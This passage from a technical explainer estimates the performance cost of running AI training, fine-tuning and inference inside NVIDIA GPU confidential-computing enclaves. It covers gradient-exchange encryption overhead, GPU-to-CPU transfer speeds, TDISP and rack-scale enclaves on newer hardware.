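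The older study is still useful for explaining how the cost grows. The GPUs pass their gradients around a ring, encrypting and decrypting them at every stop. For *n* GPUs and *k* exchanges per training step, the study counts

4 × *k* × (*n* − 1)

encryption and decryption operations. GPT-2 XL made 142 exchanges per step, which comes to 1,704 operations on four GPUs. Lee and colleagues then combined the gradients into fewer, larger exchanges, and the slowdown fell from 41.6 times to about 3. Developers normally use many small exchanges so that the GPUs can calculate while they communicate, but encryption makes small exchanges expensive.

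### Training across many servers

A run like Olmo's needs 128 eight-GPU servers. In an ordinary cluster, a network card can read gradients directly from a GPU's memory and send them to another server. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this, so the GPU has to encrypt the gradients and send them through the staging buffer to the CPU's enclave, which decrypts them and passes them to the network. The receiving server reverses the process.

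Data moves slowly between the GPU and CPU in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 GB per second in another, compared with 51.6 GB per second without protection. Using more CPU threads didn't help, because the current software encrypts each GPU's traffic on roughly one CPU core.

A service running a model on one server mostly avoids this problem, because the weights stay on the GPU after loading. Copying 140 GB of weights to a single GPU would take between 14 and 40 seconds at the measured speeds, and the server does it only at startup. In training, the gradients change at every step. If eight GPUs equally share the 140 GB of gradients for a 70-billion-parameter model, each holds 17.5 GB. Moving that out of a GPU one time takes about 1.75 seconds at 10 GB per second and about 0.34 seconds at the unprotected speed. A real exchange must also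 bring data back in and protect it on the network, although software can do some of this while the GPU calculates.

Asad and Grunseid didn't measure training or inference across servers. Lee and colleagues expect the CPU enclave to become the main bottleneck beyond eight GPUs, but they didn't test more than eight. A developer therefore can't assume that adding 13% to a large run's budget will cover the cost of enclave protection.

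Large inference services can face the same problem. Some process prompts on one group of machines and generate answers on another, so they have to move the cache between the groups quickly. A service that keeps each model on one server avoids these transfers.

### Newer hardware

NVIDIA has extended confidential mode in stages. Its August 2025 release notes list support for a virtual machine with one B200 (NVIDIA, 2025). A user in the forum thread later confirmed that an eight-GPU B200 system worked with a newer driver. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software also list support for one or several B300s. Protection within one eight-GPU server is therefore available now.

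TDISP, a standard for connecting devices to enclaves, should remove much of the detour through the staging buffer. The enclave would first check the GPU's identity and security, and the CPU and GPU would encrypt the link between them in hardware. The GPU could then read and write the virtual machine's protected memory directly. If the network card also supported the standard, it could exchange data directly with the GPU again. Gu and colleagues point out that Intel's version requires the virtual machine to trust the device, so a flaw in the GPU's firmware could expose the virtual machine's protected memory too.

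Every part of the path must support TDISP, including the CPU, the GPU and any switch between them, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). That white paper describes how the method works, but *EnclaveX* reported in June 2026 that NVIDIA didn't yet support Intel's or AMD's version for its confidential GPUs. Asad and Grunseid also say that the hardware and driver support their system needs wasn't yet shipping. TDISP wouldn't remove the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs, which they blame for the slowdown in training.

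NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks are meant to protect many more GPUs together. According to NVIDIA, each rack has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and the platform is the first to offer an enclave covering a whole rack. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would offer the platform from the second half of the year, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* later reported that production had begun. The benchmarks above used earlier GPUs, and the start of production doesn't show how well the rack-wide enclave works or how much it slows a model.

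If the feature works as announced, Olmo's 1,024 GPUs would fit into 15 protected racks instead of 128 servers. More gradients could then stay on the fast links inside a rack, but the racks would still need to exchange data over a network.

### How cost affects which stages get protection

Inference is the easiest stage to protect at a reasonable price. A provider with a large model and adapted software may lose only a few per cent of its capacity, and Cohere charges the same for its encrypted tier as for its ordinary one. A small company with an unmodified inference server could lose a third of its speed, but it can recover much of that by changing the software.

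Protection also adds little time to fine-tuning if the job fits on one server. If the 13% increase also applied to the 63-second run that Jin and colleagues measured, it would add about eight seconds. *EnclaveX* measured another 1.2 seconds for attestation, with the checking service on the same machine. For the hospital, such short delays are a weak reason to leave patient notes readable by the cloud company. Finding a provider that offers the protection and agreeing on how to screen the data would probably take far more effort.

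Pre-training is the most expensive stage, needs the most communication between servers, and has the least certain slowdown from enclaves. A developer that trains on its own machines also gains less from keeping out the operator, because it is the operator. On cost, the better choice for now is to train on well-guarded ordinary servers and use enclaves only once the weights are finished.
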